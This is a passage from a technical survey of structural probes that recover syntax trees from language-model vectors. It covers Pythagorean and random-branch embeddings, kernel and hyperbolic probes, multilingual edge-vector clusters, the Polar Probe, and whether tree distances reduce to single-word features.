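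Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power *p* below 2, some tree has no power-*p* embedding. Such an embedding must put a head's dependents at distance 1 from the head and 2^(1/*p*) from one another, because any two dependents are two edges apart in the tree. But *k* points at distance 1 from a centre cannot all be more than √(2*k*/(*k* − 1)) apart, a limit that shrinks towards √2 as *k* grows. Any power below 2 requires a distance greater than √2, so the embedding fails once the head has enough dependents. A power of 1 fails at three dependents, 1.5 at five and 1.9 at 28.

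No ordinary sentence has a verb with 28 dependents, so a power slightly below 2 would work for some real sentences. The square is the smallest power that works for all trees. Every power above 2 also works, by another result of Schoenberg's, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple way to describe the geometry of the resulting embeddings. Their argument makes the square a natural choice for trees, but it gives no reason to expect training on text to push a network towards it.

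### Random branches

Choosing a direction perpendicular to all those already in use requires keeping track of the whole tree. Coenen and colleagues point out that random directions work nearly as well, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In their random branch embedding, each word's vector is its head's vector plus a random vector of its own. The random vector has *d* independent entries drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, so its squared length is 1 on average. Computing a word's vector this way requires only the head's vector and new random numbers, which makes it easier to imagine a neural network doing something similar.

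How close it comes to a true Pythagorean embedding depends on *d*. For two words *m* links apart, the difference between their vectors is a sum of *m* random vectors, some with a minus sign. Each of its *d* coordinates has variance *m*/*d*, and the square of such a coordinate has mean *m*/*d* and variance 2(*m*/*d*)². Adding up *d* of them gives a squared distance with mean *m* and variance 2*m*²/*d*. The standard deviation is therefore

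*m*√(2/*d*).

For words four links apart, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 0.71 in 64 dimensions and 0.18 in 1,024. Coenen and colleagues give a different formula, √(*m*/2*k*), without defining *k*. If *k* is the number of dimensions, their formula approximates the standard deviation of the plain distance instead, and for four links and 64 dimensions it gives a quarter of the correct value. The true error grows in proportion to the tree distance, not its square root. In 64 dimensions, it is typically about 18% of that distance.

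Even so, this randomness would hardly ever make the minimum spanning tree miss a link. Suppose two links meet at a word, and random vectors *u* and *v* lead from it to the two outer words. The tree goes wrong here only if the outer words are closer to each other than one of them is to the middle word. If *u* and *v* have length 1, their inner product must exceed 0.5 for that to happen. In 64 dimensions, the inner product has a standard deviation of 0.125, so 0.5 is four standard deviations from its mean of zero. The 17.5% of links that the best probe of 2019 missed must therefore have other causes.

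### The length of BERT's links

Coenen and colleagues compared BERT's embeddings with the ideal. They ran Penn Treebank sentences through BERT-large, applied Hewitt and Manning's map to the vectors from layer 16 and plotted the result in two dimensions. For "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", they also plotted an exact Pythagorean embedding, a random branch embedding and an entirely random placement. They saw a clear likeness between BERT's tree and the first two. This is weak evidence, since they judged the likeness by eye from a two-dimensional picture of a 1,024-dimensional space.

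Coenen and colleagues also measured the lengths of the links. In an exact embedding, every link has squared length 1. In BERT, the average depends on the grammatical relation and ranges from about 1.2 to about 2.5. Links between a verb and its particle (as in "give up") and between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause are among the shortest. Those for multiword expressions, passive auxiliaries and loosely attached clauses are among the longest. Random branches cannot produce this pattern, because they would scatter the lengths around 1 in the same way for every relation. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's syntax has a quantitative side that traditional dependency grammar lacks.

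Uneven link lengths don't by themselves contradict the tree geometry, since Layer and Rhodes's version still fits exactly when each link has its own length. The lengths could also come partly from how the probe is trained. In a 20-word sentence, only 19 of the 190 pairs are links, so training may leave links too long if that improves the fit on the other 171 pairs.

Longer links are not harder to recover. The spanning tree includes a link when it is shorter than its competitors, even if its length is far from 1. Vigneaux and colleagues scored the probe separately for each relation and found that multiword expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the relations it recovered best, while adverbial clauses were near the bottom. The link lengths would suggest roughly the reverse, though their main results come from BERT-base and a probe of rank 64. Recovery also varied widely between relations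 in the four other models they tested, including ModernBERT and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

### Probes with a kernel

If the vectors contained an exact Pythagorean embedding of the tree in a linear subspace, no other kind of probe could do better than the structural probe. Several studies have found probes that do better, which raises the question of what we can infer about the vectors from these gains.

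White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the inner product in the probe space with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. This bends the space without adding any numbers to learn. Their best kernel was the radial basis function (RBF), which turns the flat squared distance *D* into a new squared distance

2 − 2 exp(−*D*/2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. They tested it on the last layer of multilingual BERT, with Universal Dependencies treebanks in six languages and at most 12,000 sentences for each.

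| Language | UUAS, flat | UUAS, RBF | Distance Spearman, flat | Distance Spearman, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

UUAS rose in every language, by 2.6 to 8.4 points, and each gain was statistically significant. Two other kernels did not help consistently. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly.

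The RBF probe's gain in UUAS shows that a better linear map existed than the one that flat training found. For any given B, the RBF distance rises whenever the flat distance rises, so the two rank the pairs of words identically and produce the same spanning tree. The B that the RBF probe learned would therefore give exactly the same links without the kernel.

The kernel probably helped by changing the training. Its squared distance can never exceed 2, so the probe cannot match a tree distance of 7, and pairs that are far apart soon stop influencing B. Training concentrates on nearby words, which determine UUAS. White and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why the distance Spearman did not improve along with UUAS. It fell in English, Finnish and Korean. Their printed formulas for the flat probe use the unsquared distance. If their code did too, the baseline was weaker than the 2019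 probe.

Another proposed explanation for the gain is that the RBF kernel resembles BERT's attention. Attention weights depend on the exponential of an inner product, and the two formulas agree up to a constant factor if all mapped vectors have length 1. But attention applies a different map to each of the two words, while the probe applies the same map to both, and the experiment did not test whether the mapped vectors have equal lengths.

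Pal and Pawar could not reproduce these probes because they found the description of the distance unclear. They built their own versions, which apply a non-linear function to each mapped vector separately. On the last layer of BERT, their RBF probe scored 69.71 against 66.65 for the linear one, and on BERT-large 60.77 against 60.10. Their printed formula reduces each word to a single number, which would place the whole sentence on a line. The minimum spanning tree of points on a line is always a chain, and such a chain is unlikely to contain 70% of the syntactic links. Their code probably computed something else, so the three-point gain is hard to interpret.

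### Hyperbolic space

The hyperbolic probe of Chen and colleagues is a more serious alternative, because its distance is not just an increasing function of the Euclidean distance. It maps each embedding linearly to 64 dimensions, then uses a fixed function to place the result inside a ball where distances grow rapidly towards the edge. Training matches the squared hyperbolic distance to the tree distance. UUAS rose from 79.8 to 83.7 on layer 7 of BERT-base, and from 77.0 to 79.8 on ELMo. The gains were largest for long sentences and for relations whose words tend to be far apart, and the hyperbolic probe had a particular advantage with few dimensions.

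Chen and colleagues motivate the curved space by the difficulty of fitting trees into a flat one. That difficulty comes from using unsquared distances or too few dimensions. *Hyperbolic spaces are of strictly negative type* proves the property in its title, so by Schoenberg's criterion, any finite set of points in hyperbolic space can be matched to points in flat space whose squared distances equal the hyperbolic distances. Hyperbolic distance can therefore save dimensions, but squared flat distance can reproduce any table of distances it produces. Chen and colleagues squared the hyperbolic distance as well, so this result does not cover their probe. The usual reason for choosing hyperbolic space, that unsquared hyperbolic distances suit trees, does not apply to their probe either.

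The depth results suggest caution about the size of the curved probe's gain. Depth uses only distances from the centre, and the function that places a vector in the ball puts it at a hyperbolic distance from the centre equal to twice its flat length. The curved probe can therefore make exactly the same depth predictions as a flat probe of the same rank. Yet it found the root in 91.3% of sentences for BERT-base, against 88.0% for the flat probe, a difference that must come from training. The flat scores in the comparison are identical to those Hewitt and Manning published in 2019, so differences in training may account for some of the gain on distances too.

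Chen and colleagues found better evidence for the curvature by varying it. The scores were best at a curvature of about −1 and fell to those of the flat probe as the curvature approached zero. This suggests that the curved distance fits BERT's vectors somewhat better, but Chen and colleagues write that they cannot conclude that the syntactic subspace is hyperbolic. A probe with a different distance can do better because the vectors have the matching geometry, or because the probe is less affected by the particular ways in which the vectors depart from a perfect tree.

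Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for tree-like distances in ten newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, without using a probe. They took the raw vectors of all the tokens in a prompt and tested sets of four. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. Their statistic is half the gap between those two sums, divided by the largest distance in the prompt, so lower values mean more tree-like distances. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, they report about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the last layer. The middle layers, where structural probes have found the most syntax, were the least tree-like by this measure.

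The two findings can both hold, because Yang and colleagues measured whole vectors and did not compare them with parse trees. A structural probe discards most of the vectors' dimensions. Even a perfect Pythagorean embedding would fail their test slightly, because its unsquared distances are the square roots of tree distances. Their reported values must also come from some calculation other than the one they describe. The statistic as they define it cannot exceed 0.5, since the triangle inequality limits the difference between the two largest sums to at most the largest distance.

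## What distance and depth leave out: who did what to whom

Perfect tree distances and depths would still not show who chased whom. In "The dog chased cats yesterday" the dog does the chasing, and in "Cats chased the dog yesterday" the cats do. The second sentence has this tree:

```
chased
├── Cats
├── dog
│   └── the
└── yesterday
```

The second sentence has the same tree as the first, with two branches in a different order. Every word keeps its depth, and all ten tree distances stay the same, although the distance in word order changes for eight of the ten pairs. A structural probe that made no errors would therefore give the same output for two sentences with opposite meanings.

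Distances and depths record which words attach to which, but not the roles of the attached words. In the first sentence, "cats" and "yesterday" have the same depth and the same distance to every other word, so the numbers don't show which is the thing chased and which is the time. Depth does show which of two linked words is the head, but Zhou (2026) points out in the lecture *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models* that the type of link remains unspecified. A reader who also had the word order could often guess the roles in English, where the subject usually comes before the verb. That method fails in "the cats that the dog chased", where both nouns come before the verb.

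The model's vectors may still encode the roles. Rotating a Pythagorean embedding changes no distance or depth, so the arrangements for the two sentences could be rotated copies of each other, with "dog" in one direction from "chased" when it is the subject and in another when it is the object. Reading roles from the vectors requires directions that have the same meaning in every sentence. One could look for them in the edge vectors between linked words.

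### Edge vectors in eleven languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, examined edge vectors from a structural probe they had trained only on tree distances, so nothing in its training distinguished a subject from an object. They probed multilingual BERT, a 110-million-parameter model trained on text in 104 languages, in eleven of those languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Farsi, Finnish, French, German, Indonesian, Latvian and Spanish. The trees came from Universal Dependencies, which uses the same relation labels for every language.

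They first checked that the probe works outside English and tested whether a probe trained on some languages works on another. The table gives averages over the eleven languages.

| Source of the tree | UUAS | Distance Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Word-order chain | 47.9 | 0.55 |
| Probe on a model with random attention layers | 52.9 | 0.65 |
| Probe trained on the test language | 76.8 | 0.82 |
| Probe trained on the best other language | 68.5 | 0.78 |
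| Probe trained on the ten other languages | 70.4 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on all eleven languages | 74.1 | 0.80 |

The random model is a fairly demanding baseline because it keeps multilingual BERT's trained vectors for word pieces and positions. Chi and colleagues picked the "best other language" after seeing the scores, which biases that row upward. The probe trained on the ten other languages involves no such choice, and its gain over the stronger baseline is about 70% of the gain from training on the test language. This share varies widely between languages. When the probe has seen no trees from the test language, UUAS falls only from 79.4 to 75.5 for Spanish, but from 66.3 to 51.3 for Chinese, which is 7 points above the baseline.

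So multilingual BERT seems to use overlapping directions for the syntax of different languages. Probes transferred better between two languages when the parts of the embedding space they used were at smaller angles to each other (an average rank correlation of 0.78 with UUAS). Chi and colleagues could not rule out that some of the transfer comes from word pieces that languages share, though language pairs with hardly any shared pieces also showed some transfer.

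One experiment tested whether transfer depends on languages having the same word order. French puts some adjectives before the noun and some after it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives before the noun found 84.3% of the French adjective-noun links when the adjective came first and 86.2% when it came second. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put adjectives after the noun found 86.6% and 88.1%. The order in the training languages made no real difference, but these links are easy to find because an adjective usually stands right next to its noun in either order.

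Chi and colleagues reduced the probe space to 32 dimensions and computed the edge vector B(*h*head − *h*dependent) for 100,000 links from all eleven languages. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which places points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. The links fell into clusters that largely matched the Universal Dependencies labels, and links with the same label from different languages shared a cluster. Subjects and objects formed separate clusters, although the probe's distances do not distinguish them.

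The clusters did not always match the labels. Indirect objects clustered with direct objects. Determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives. Negatives such as "not" formed a separate group, although Universal Dependencies classes them as ordinary adverbs. Other splits followed word order. Adjectives before the noun were separate from adjectives after it, and prepositional phrases that modify a verb, such as "in the garden", tended to cluster with subjects when they came near the start of a sentence and with objects when they came later. Position may therefore explain part of the separation between subjects and objects, but the experiment did not test how much.

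The probe received no labels, so it cannot have memorised them. This makes the clusters better evidence than a high score from a classifier trained on labels. But an edge vector contains traces of both its words, so links between a noun and "the" may cluster simply because they all include "the". In the model with random attention layers, many clusters did form around single words, such as "for" and French "pour". The split between subjects and objects is harder to explain this way, since both relations typically join a verb and a noun.

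Chi and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and gave no score for how well they match the labels. When they replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis, which shows the two directions in which the data vary most, they saw no significant pattern. So links of one type may be near each other in the probe space without all pointing the same way.

### The Polar Probe

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) tested the stronger claim that each relation type has its own direction. Polar coordinates locate a point by a distance and an angle. The Polar Probe uses the distance between two words to predict whether they are linked, and the angle of their edge vector to predict the link's type and which word is the head.

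The probe is a single matrix B, trained on two losses at once. One is the 2019 distance loss over all pairs of words. The other uses only linked words. It takes the edge vectors *e* and *e*′ of two links, usually from different sentences, and compares their directions after mapping:

(1/|Ω|) × Σ over *e*, *e*′ of (cos(B*e*, B*e*′) − same(*e*, *e*′))²

Here Ω is the set of links, and same(*e*, *e*′) is 1 if the two links have the same relation type and 0 otherwise. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The angle loss is zero if all subject links point the same way, all object links point the same way, and the two kinds are perpendicular. Reversing an edge vector flips the sign of its cosine, so the calculation must orient all links consistently. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues made the orientation explicit by multiplying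 each edge vector by +1 or −1. The total loss is the distance loss plus ten times the angle loss.

After training, each relation's prototype is the average of its mapped edge vectors. For a new pair of words, the probe picks the relation whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with their mapped edge vector. The sign of the cosine then identifies the head, so a depth probe is unnecessary.

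Suppose the probe space has two dimensions, with the subject prototype at (1, 0) and the object prototype at (0, 1), both computed as head minus dependent. If "chased" minus "dog" maps to (0.9, 0.2), its cosine is 0.98 with the subject prototype and 0.22 with the object prototype. The label is therefore "subject", and the positive sign makes "chased" the head. Subtracting in the other order gives −0.98, which leads to the same label and head. In the swapped sentence, the difference would have to map to something like (0.1, 1.0), which has nearly the same length but a different direction, for "dog" to be labeled the object.

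Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe on 11,827 sentences of the English Web Treebank, using BERT-large and two left-to-right models from 2023, Llama-2 and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters each. They used AUC to measure how well direction separates relation types. AUC is the probability that two links of the same type have a higher cosine than two links of different types, so chance is 50%.

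| Edge vectors | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95 |
| Raw embeddings, no probe | 80 |
| Structural probe | 74 |
| Polar Probe on a randomly initialised model | 50 |

The raw embeddings do better than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this is because words with the same part of speech lie close together in a model's vector space, so every link from a noun to "the" has roughly the same direction, as does every link from a verb to an adverb. These shared directions do not separate subjects from objects.

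The structural probe probably does worse because training on distances discourages this shared component. "Dog" and "cats" are both nouns attached to "chased", so the difference between verbs and nouns contributes equally to both edge vectors and makes their directions more similar. The edge vectors must be at right angles to represent the tree exactly, so a B that fits distances well should suppress the verb-noun difference.

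The 50% on the random model shows that the probe cannot sort relations without help from the model's training. But this comparison is weak if the random model also lost its trained word vectors. Chi and colleagues' random model kept them, and running a Polar Probe on such a model would show how much of the probe's success comes from word identity alone.

The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage of links in which a parse gets the words, the head and the label right. At layer 16, where all three models peaked, the Polar Probe scored 70.2 on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama-2 and 60.6 on Mistral. For Llama-2, this was nearly double the structural probe's LAS, while UUAS was about the same for both probes. BERT-large may score highest because its vector for each word also reflects the words that come after it.

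On Llama-2, the probe performed best with 128 dimensions. Diego-Simón and colleagues also expanded the short sentence "The book fascinates my teacher" into longer ones, up to "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot, the words of the main clause kept almost the same positions in every version. However, tests in 2025 found that the probe often fails on some other simple constructions.

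### Labels from single words

A probe can also find the label without using the edge vector. Since no word has more than one head, the label of a link can be treated as a property of its dependent, such as "subject" for "dog". In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) use this fact to build a probe with two matrices. The first works like B in the structural probe. The second turns each word's vector into 37 scores, one for each Universal Dependencies relation, and the highest score gives the label.

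The word with the highest score for "root" becomes the root. The probe then adds the remaining words one at a time, each time taking the word nearest to any word already in the tree, and every link points away from the root. In "The dog chased cats yesterday", it would start from "chased" and could add "dog", then "The", "cats" and "yesterday". If it wrongly picked "dog" as the root, the link between "dog" and "chased" would point the wrong way, even if the distances were perfect.

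On multilingual BERT, this probe reached an average LAS of 60 across 13 languages, or 67 when labels were ignored. A full parser that also adjusted multilingual BERT's weights scored 88 and 91 on the same measures. It had 183 million adjustable parameters, compared with the probe's 127,000. A reimplementation of the 2020 probe that takes direction from depth found about 3 points more of the directed links than this probe did, but it can't label them.

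The probe labelled function words such as determiners about as well as the parser did, probably because few words can fill those roles. It also identified subjects and, less well, objects. Those results are more relevant to who did what to whom, since you can't tell from a noun's part of speech whether it is a subject or an object.

Diego-Simón and colleagues write that the Polar Probe matches this labelled probe. The figures aren't closely comparable, because 70.2 is for English and BERT-large, while 60 is an average over 13 languages with a smaller model and includes punctuation. The comparison does show that a model may not need a special code for relations. If the vector for "dog" has a component for "subject", that component also appears, with a minus sign, in "chased" minus "dog". Subject links would then automatically have a consistent direction. The labelled probe still uses the distances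 to match each subject to its verb.

### Fixed directions against tree distances

The Polar Probe's two losses cannot both reach zero on most sentences. The 2024 paper doesn't discuss this conflict, but a short calculation shows it. Suppose each relation type has its own unit vector, at right angles to all the others, and every link exactly matches the vector for its type. The vector from one word to another is then the sum of the link vectors along the path, with opposite signs for links going up and down the tree. The squared distance is the sum, over all relation types, of the squared difference between the number of downward and upward links of that type.

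| Words | Links on the path | Tree distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" and "cats" in the running example | determiner and subject up, object down | 3 | 3 |
| "big" and "black" in "big black dogs" | adjective up, adjective down | 2 | 0 |
| "brother" and "shop" in "the brother of the owner of the shop" | noun modifier down, twice | 2 | 4 |
| "The" and "the" in "The dog chased the cats" | determiner and subject up, object and determiner down | 4 | 2 |

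Two adjectives that modify the same noun are at the same point, because both are one adjective step away from the noun. In a chain of two links of the same type, the second step goes in the same direction as the first instead of at a right angle to it, so the squared distance between the ends of the chain is 4.

Adding the vectors also loses the order of the steps, since the sum is the same in any order. In "The dog that bit cats chased mice that foxes fear", the path from "chased" to "cats" follows a subject link, a relative-clause link and an object link. The path from "chased" to "foxes" follows the same three types of link in reverse order. "Cats" and "foxes" would therefore occupy the same point, although they are six links apart.

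The squared distances are all correct only if no relation occurs twice in the sentence. This holds for the running example but not for "The dog chased the cats", which has two determiner relations. A Pythagorean embedding needs a new perpendicular direction for every link, but fixed type vectors provide only one per relation, at most 37 in all.

A trained probe can give up some accuracy in its distances so that a link's direction indicates its relation type. Suppose links of the same type have length 1 and a cosine of *c* with one another. Two words with the same head and the same relation to it, such as two adjectives modifying one noun, are then at squared distance 2 − 2*c*, and the ends of a chain of two such links are at 2 + 2*c*. At *c* = 0, the distances match the tree exactly. As long as *c* is below 0.5, the two adjectives are farther from each other than from their noun, so the minimum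 spanning tree still attaches both correctly. With *c* = 0.4, each link would have a cosine of about 0.63 with its type's prototype and about 0 with the others, which is enough to read the label.

This may be how the Polar Probe keeps the structural probe's UUAS while adding labels. Alternatively, its cosines may be much higher while barely lowering UUAS, because two adjectives at the same point produce only one wrong link. The distance Spearman correlation would be more sensitive, but Diego-Simón and colleagues scored the structure only with UUAS.

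### From subjects to agents

Even a fully labelled parse does not directly answer who did what to whom. In "Cats were chased by the dog", "cats" is the subject, but the dog does the chasing. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) trained Polar Probes on relations of meaning instead of grammar. One of their five kinds of text described people who follow or help one another, with active or passive wording chosen at random, as in "The farmer is helped by the teacher". After each description, they listed the people in a fixed order and took the vectors from that list, so the positions of the words gave no clue to the relations.

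The probes did best in layers 12 to 15 of Llama-3-8B. Across the five kinds of text, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.8 for the distances between entities and between 0.5 and 0.7 for relation types. The correlation was near zero on a randomly initialised model. In the texts about people who follow and help, the score for relation types fell by more than half when the descriptions included two more people.

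This version of the probe uses the plain distance and a loss that depends only on how the distances rank. That removes the problem with chains, because two steps of length 1 in the same direction add up to a length of 2. Two people who stand in the same relation to a third still get the same position. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that a polar code cannot exactly represent many-to-many relations like this, or relations whose order matters, such as "mother of" and "father of" in a family tree. To avoid both kinds, they placed each person in the stories about following and helping on a two-dimensional grid, with "follows" along one axis and "helps" along the other, so nobody could follow two people. A dog that chases two cats would not fit on such a grid.

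## Whether tree geometry reduces to features of single words

A structural probe receives only two vectors, one for each word. If each vector is a sum of features of a single token, as many interpretability researchers assume, the tree distance between "dog" and "cats" must be determined by the features of those two words. In that case, the tree geometry may be only an indirect way of describing single words.

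This argument can support a weak or a strong claim of reduction. The weak claim is that every distance the probe predicts is a function of two single-word vectors, which is true but explains little about syntax. The strong claim is that the distances follow from a fixed list of features that have the same meaning in every sentence. This would explain a lot about syntax, but the evidence so far supports only part of it.

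### Two lengths and a match

If *x* and *y* are the vectors B*h* of two words, their squared distance expands, as before, to

‖*x* − *y*‖² = ‖*x*‖² + ‖*y*‖² − 2 *x*·*y*.

The distance is a quadratic function of the two words' own properties, because the numbers in *x* all come from one word and those in *y* from the other. This is the weak reduction, and it can be established without an experiment.

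The first two terms each depend on one word, and in an exact embedding with the root at zero they equal the words' depths. Their sum is 3 for "The" and "dog", which are one link apart, and also for "The" and "cats", which are three links apart. Only the cross term, which reflects the words' lowest common ancestor, distinguishes the two pairs.

Replacing depth with some other number per word would not help. Suppose the distance between two words were the sum of their numbers. The distances among "chased", "dog" and "cats" are 1, 1 and 2, so the numbers must be 0 for "chased" and 1 each for "dog" and "cats". "The" is one link from "dog", so its number must be 0. But then the distance between "The" and "chased" would be 0, although they are two links apart.

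The inner product in the cross term measures how well two words match, since it is large when they have similar values in the same coordinates. Whether two people share a birthday likewise depends only on each person's birthday, but one person's birth date alone doesn't show whether they share it with Anna. The weak reduction is correct in the same sense. The single-word vectors determine the relation, but finding it requires comparing them.

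### Lists of features and their critics

The strong reduction would be more informative, because researchers could write down what each feature means once and use the same list to interpret any sentence. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a theory of this kind in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They postulate that a model builds its vector for each text by adding up a few features, which are directions from one fixed list. They prove that under certain conditions this list is unique. A shorter list that describes the vectors exactly would need at least twice as many features for some texts.

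They tested the theory with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned list, or dictionary. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, usually produced no shared directions, and the overlap never exceeded 15%.

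This is good evidence for a fixed list of features, but the two models in the experiment produce one vector for a whole text. Peng and colleagues illustrate their theory with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The features they expect include a mention of Djokovic, a mention of Nadal and a decisive victory. These three would also be present if Nadal had overwhelmed Djokovic. Adding a feature for "Djokovic won" would separate the two cases, but the list would then need an entry for every possible winner.

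Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, raise a general form of this objection, that cataloguing the features of each token separately might miss important relational information. Adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same sum whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. They survey ways a network could represent such relations. It can transform one of the two vectors with a matrix before adding it, so that swapping the two changes the sum. It can also encode the relation in the geometric relationship between two tokens' vectors, and their main example of this is the structural probe.

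Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a compromise that replaces the flat list with pairs of a content and a role, such as "actor" and "subject". To represent each pair, they multiply every number in the content's vector by every number in the role's, and they add up the results to get the vector for the sentence. They tested this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. The pairs accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the vectors of three language models, and more than 90% in three embedding models.

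Zhang and McCoy also built autoencoders with 159 features, one for each word in a given role. These reconstructed the vectors almost as well as trained autoencoders, so a dictionary can work well on vectors that have more structure than a list. But each test sentence had just one subject, one verb and one object, so the role alone identified the word. The role would not be enough in "The dog that cats fear chased mice", which has two subjects. Zhang and McCoy leave syntax trees to future work.

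Some of the disagreement comes from treating two assumptions as one. In the comments on the blog post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, its author agrees with a commenter that linear encoding and interpretable features are logically independent. A model could encode everything as directions with no meaning people can state, or it could encode meaningful features in a more complicated format. The strong reduction requires both directions and stable meanings.

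### What a high score leaves open

The probe's success cannot show that a direction in its space means the same thing in every sentence. The training loss compares only vectors from the same sentence, and rotating those vectors together leaves the distances between them unchanged. Each sentence could therefore have its own rotation without changing the loss, the UUAS or the distance Spearman. The probe could score perfectly whether the direction from verb to subject was the same in every sentence or arbitrary in each.

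Showing that directions are stable requires comparing sentences, as Chi and colleagues did when they found that links of the same type cluster together. Still, there is some reason to expect a model to reuse directions, because it applies the same weights to every sentence. The direction it gives to a link must therefore depend on something in the sentence, most obviously the link's type, the positions of its words or the words themselves. Each of these leads to a different list of features.

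### Four candidate lists

The most literal list of features consists of the coordinates of the exact embedding, with one yes-or-no feature per link. These features reproduce the distances exactly, but a feature such as "lies below the link from 'chased' to 'dog'" means nothing in "The boy wrote poems yesterday", because that link exists only in its own sentence. A model could still work this way by giving every link a new random direction, and it would then have a tree geometry without any features that carry over between sentences.

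Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence that some language models mark two tokens as belonging together by giving them nearly equal identifier vectors. Since only the match matters, the identifiers could be random in each text, and a feature dictionary might find no useful pattern in them.

If every syntactic link had a fresh direction, two subject links from different sentences would be no more alike than a subject link and an object link. The clusters in multilingual BERT contradict this, so fresh directions could be at most part of the explanation. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest removing the direction that all adjective-noun links share and checking whether the remainder identifies which noun each adjective modifies.

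A second list of features counts the links of each type on a word's path to the root, with one number for subject links, one for object links, and so on. These features mean the same in every sentence, but they put two adjectives of one noun at the same point, as the fixed type directions of the Polar Probe do. If a model relied on them, the probe would often link the two adjectives to each other, but it would seldom make this mistake with two dependents of different types. Sorting the probe's errors by whether the wrongly linked dependents share a type would test whether the model relies on these features.

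Another possibility is that each word's vector records which word is its head, by position or by identity. Wattenberg and Viégas compare the positional version to a pointer in a computer program, which stores the location of data instead of the data. Suppose each position in the sentence has its own unit vector in the probe space, perpendicular to the others, and a word's vector is the unit vector for its own position plus half the unit vector for its head's position. If "dog" is the second word and its head is the third, its vector is the second unit vector plus half the third. Words linked in the syntax tree then have a squared distance of 1.25 or 1.5, two dependents of the same head have a squared distance of 2, and all other pairs are farther apart. The minimum spanning tree therefore matches the syntax tree for every sentence.

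The table shows what type counts and head positions give for "Very big black dogs chased small cats".

| Pair | Tree distance | Type counts | Own and head's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very, big | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| big, black | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| big, cats | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| big, small | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Very, small | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Distances computed from head positions recover the tree perfectly, but they stop growing once words are more than three links apart. UUAS doesn't capture this because it scores only the tree's edges. A plot of predicted against true distance would show it.

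A word's vector could also have one feature for each position in the sentence, present when the word at that position is the word itself or one of its ancestors. The root's position can be left out because every word shares that feature. In the running example, "The" then has the features for positions 1 and 2, and "cats" has only the feature for position 4. They differ in three features, and their tree distance is three. The number of differing features equals the tree distance for every pair of words in every sentence. For sentences of up to 64 words, 64 features are enough. The strong reduction is therefore mathematically possible, but only experiments can show whether a model works this way.

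Putting "Then" in front of the running example is an easy way to test whether link directions depend on ancestor positions. It moves every word one position later but leaves the tree among the original words unchanged. If directions depend on ancestor positions, every link should change direction. If they depend on type or on the words, they should hardly change. Type clusters also count against a purely positional code, unless they reflect the usual places of subjects and objects in a sentence.

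A feature that records which word is the head does not depend on position, but it fails when words repeat. In "The man who saw the dog saw the cat", "dog" depends on the first "saw" and "cat" on the second, but the feature "head is 'saw'" puts "dog" equally near both verbs. If a model relied on such features, changing the first "saw" to "heard" should noticeably improve the probe's tree. The list of features would also need an entry for every word that can be a head.

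The last candidate is content copied from the head. Attention could add a transformed copy of the vector for "chased" to the vector for "dog", which would then contain some of the verb's meaning and grammar. If each word's vector were its own content plus its head's complete vector, including what the head had copied from its own head, the result would be a tree embedding of the kind Coenen and colleagues described. Each word's own content would serve as the new perpendicular direction. The features would be ordinary ones like "animal" or "past tense", stored once for the word itself and again for its head.

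Here the distances depend on what the words mean. "Big" and "black" share everything they copied from "dogs", so the squared distance between them is 2 − 2*c*, where *c* is the cosine between their own contents. If *c* is 0.6, the squared distance is 0.8, and the spanning tree wrongly links the two adjectives. The probe should therefore make more mistakes on "big, huge dogs" than on "big, black dogs". If it relied on type counts, it should make equally many mistakes on both phrases, and if it relied on position features, it should make none.

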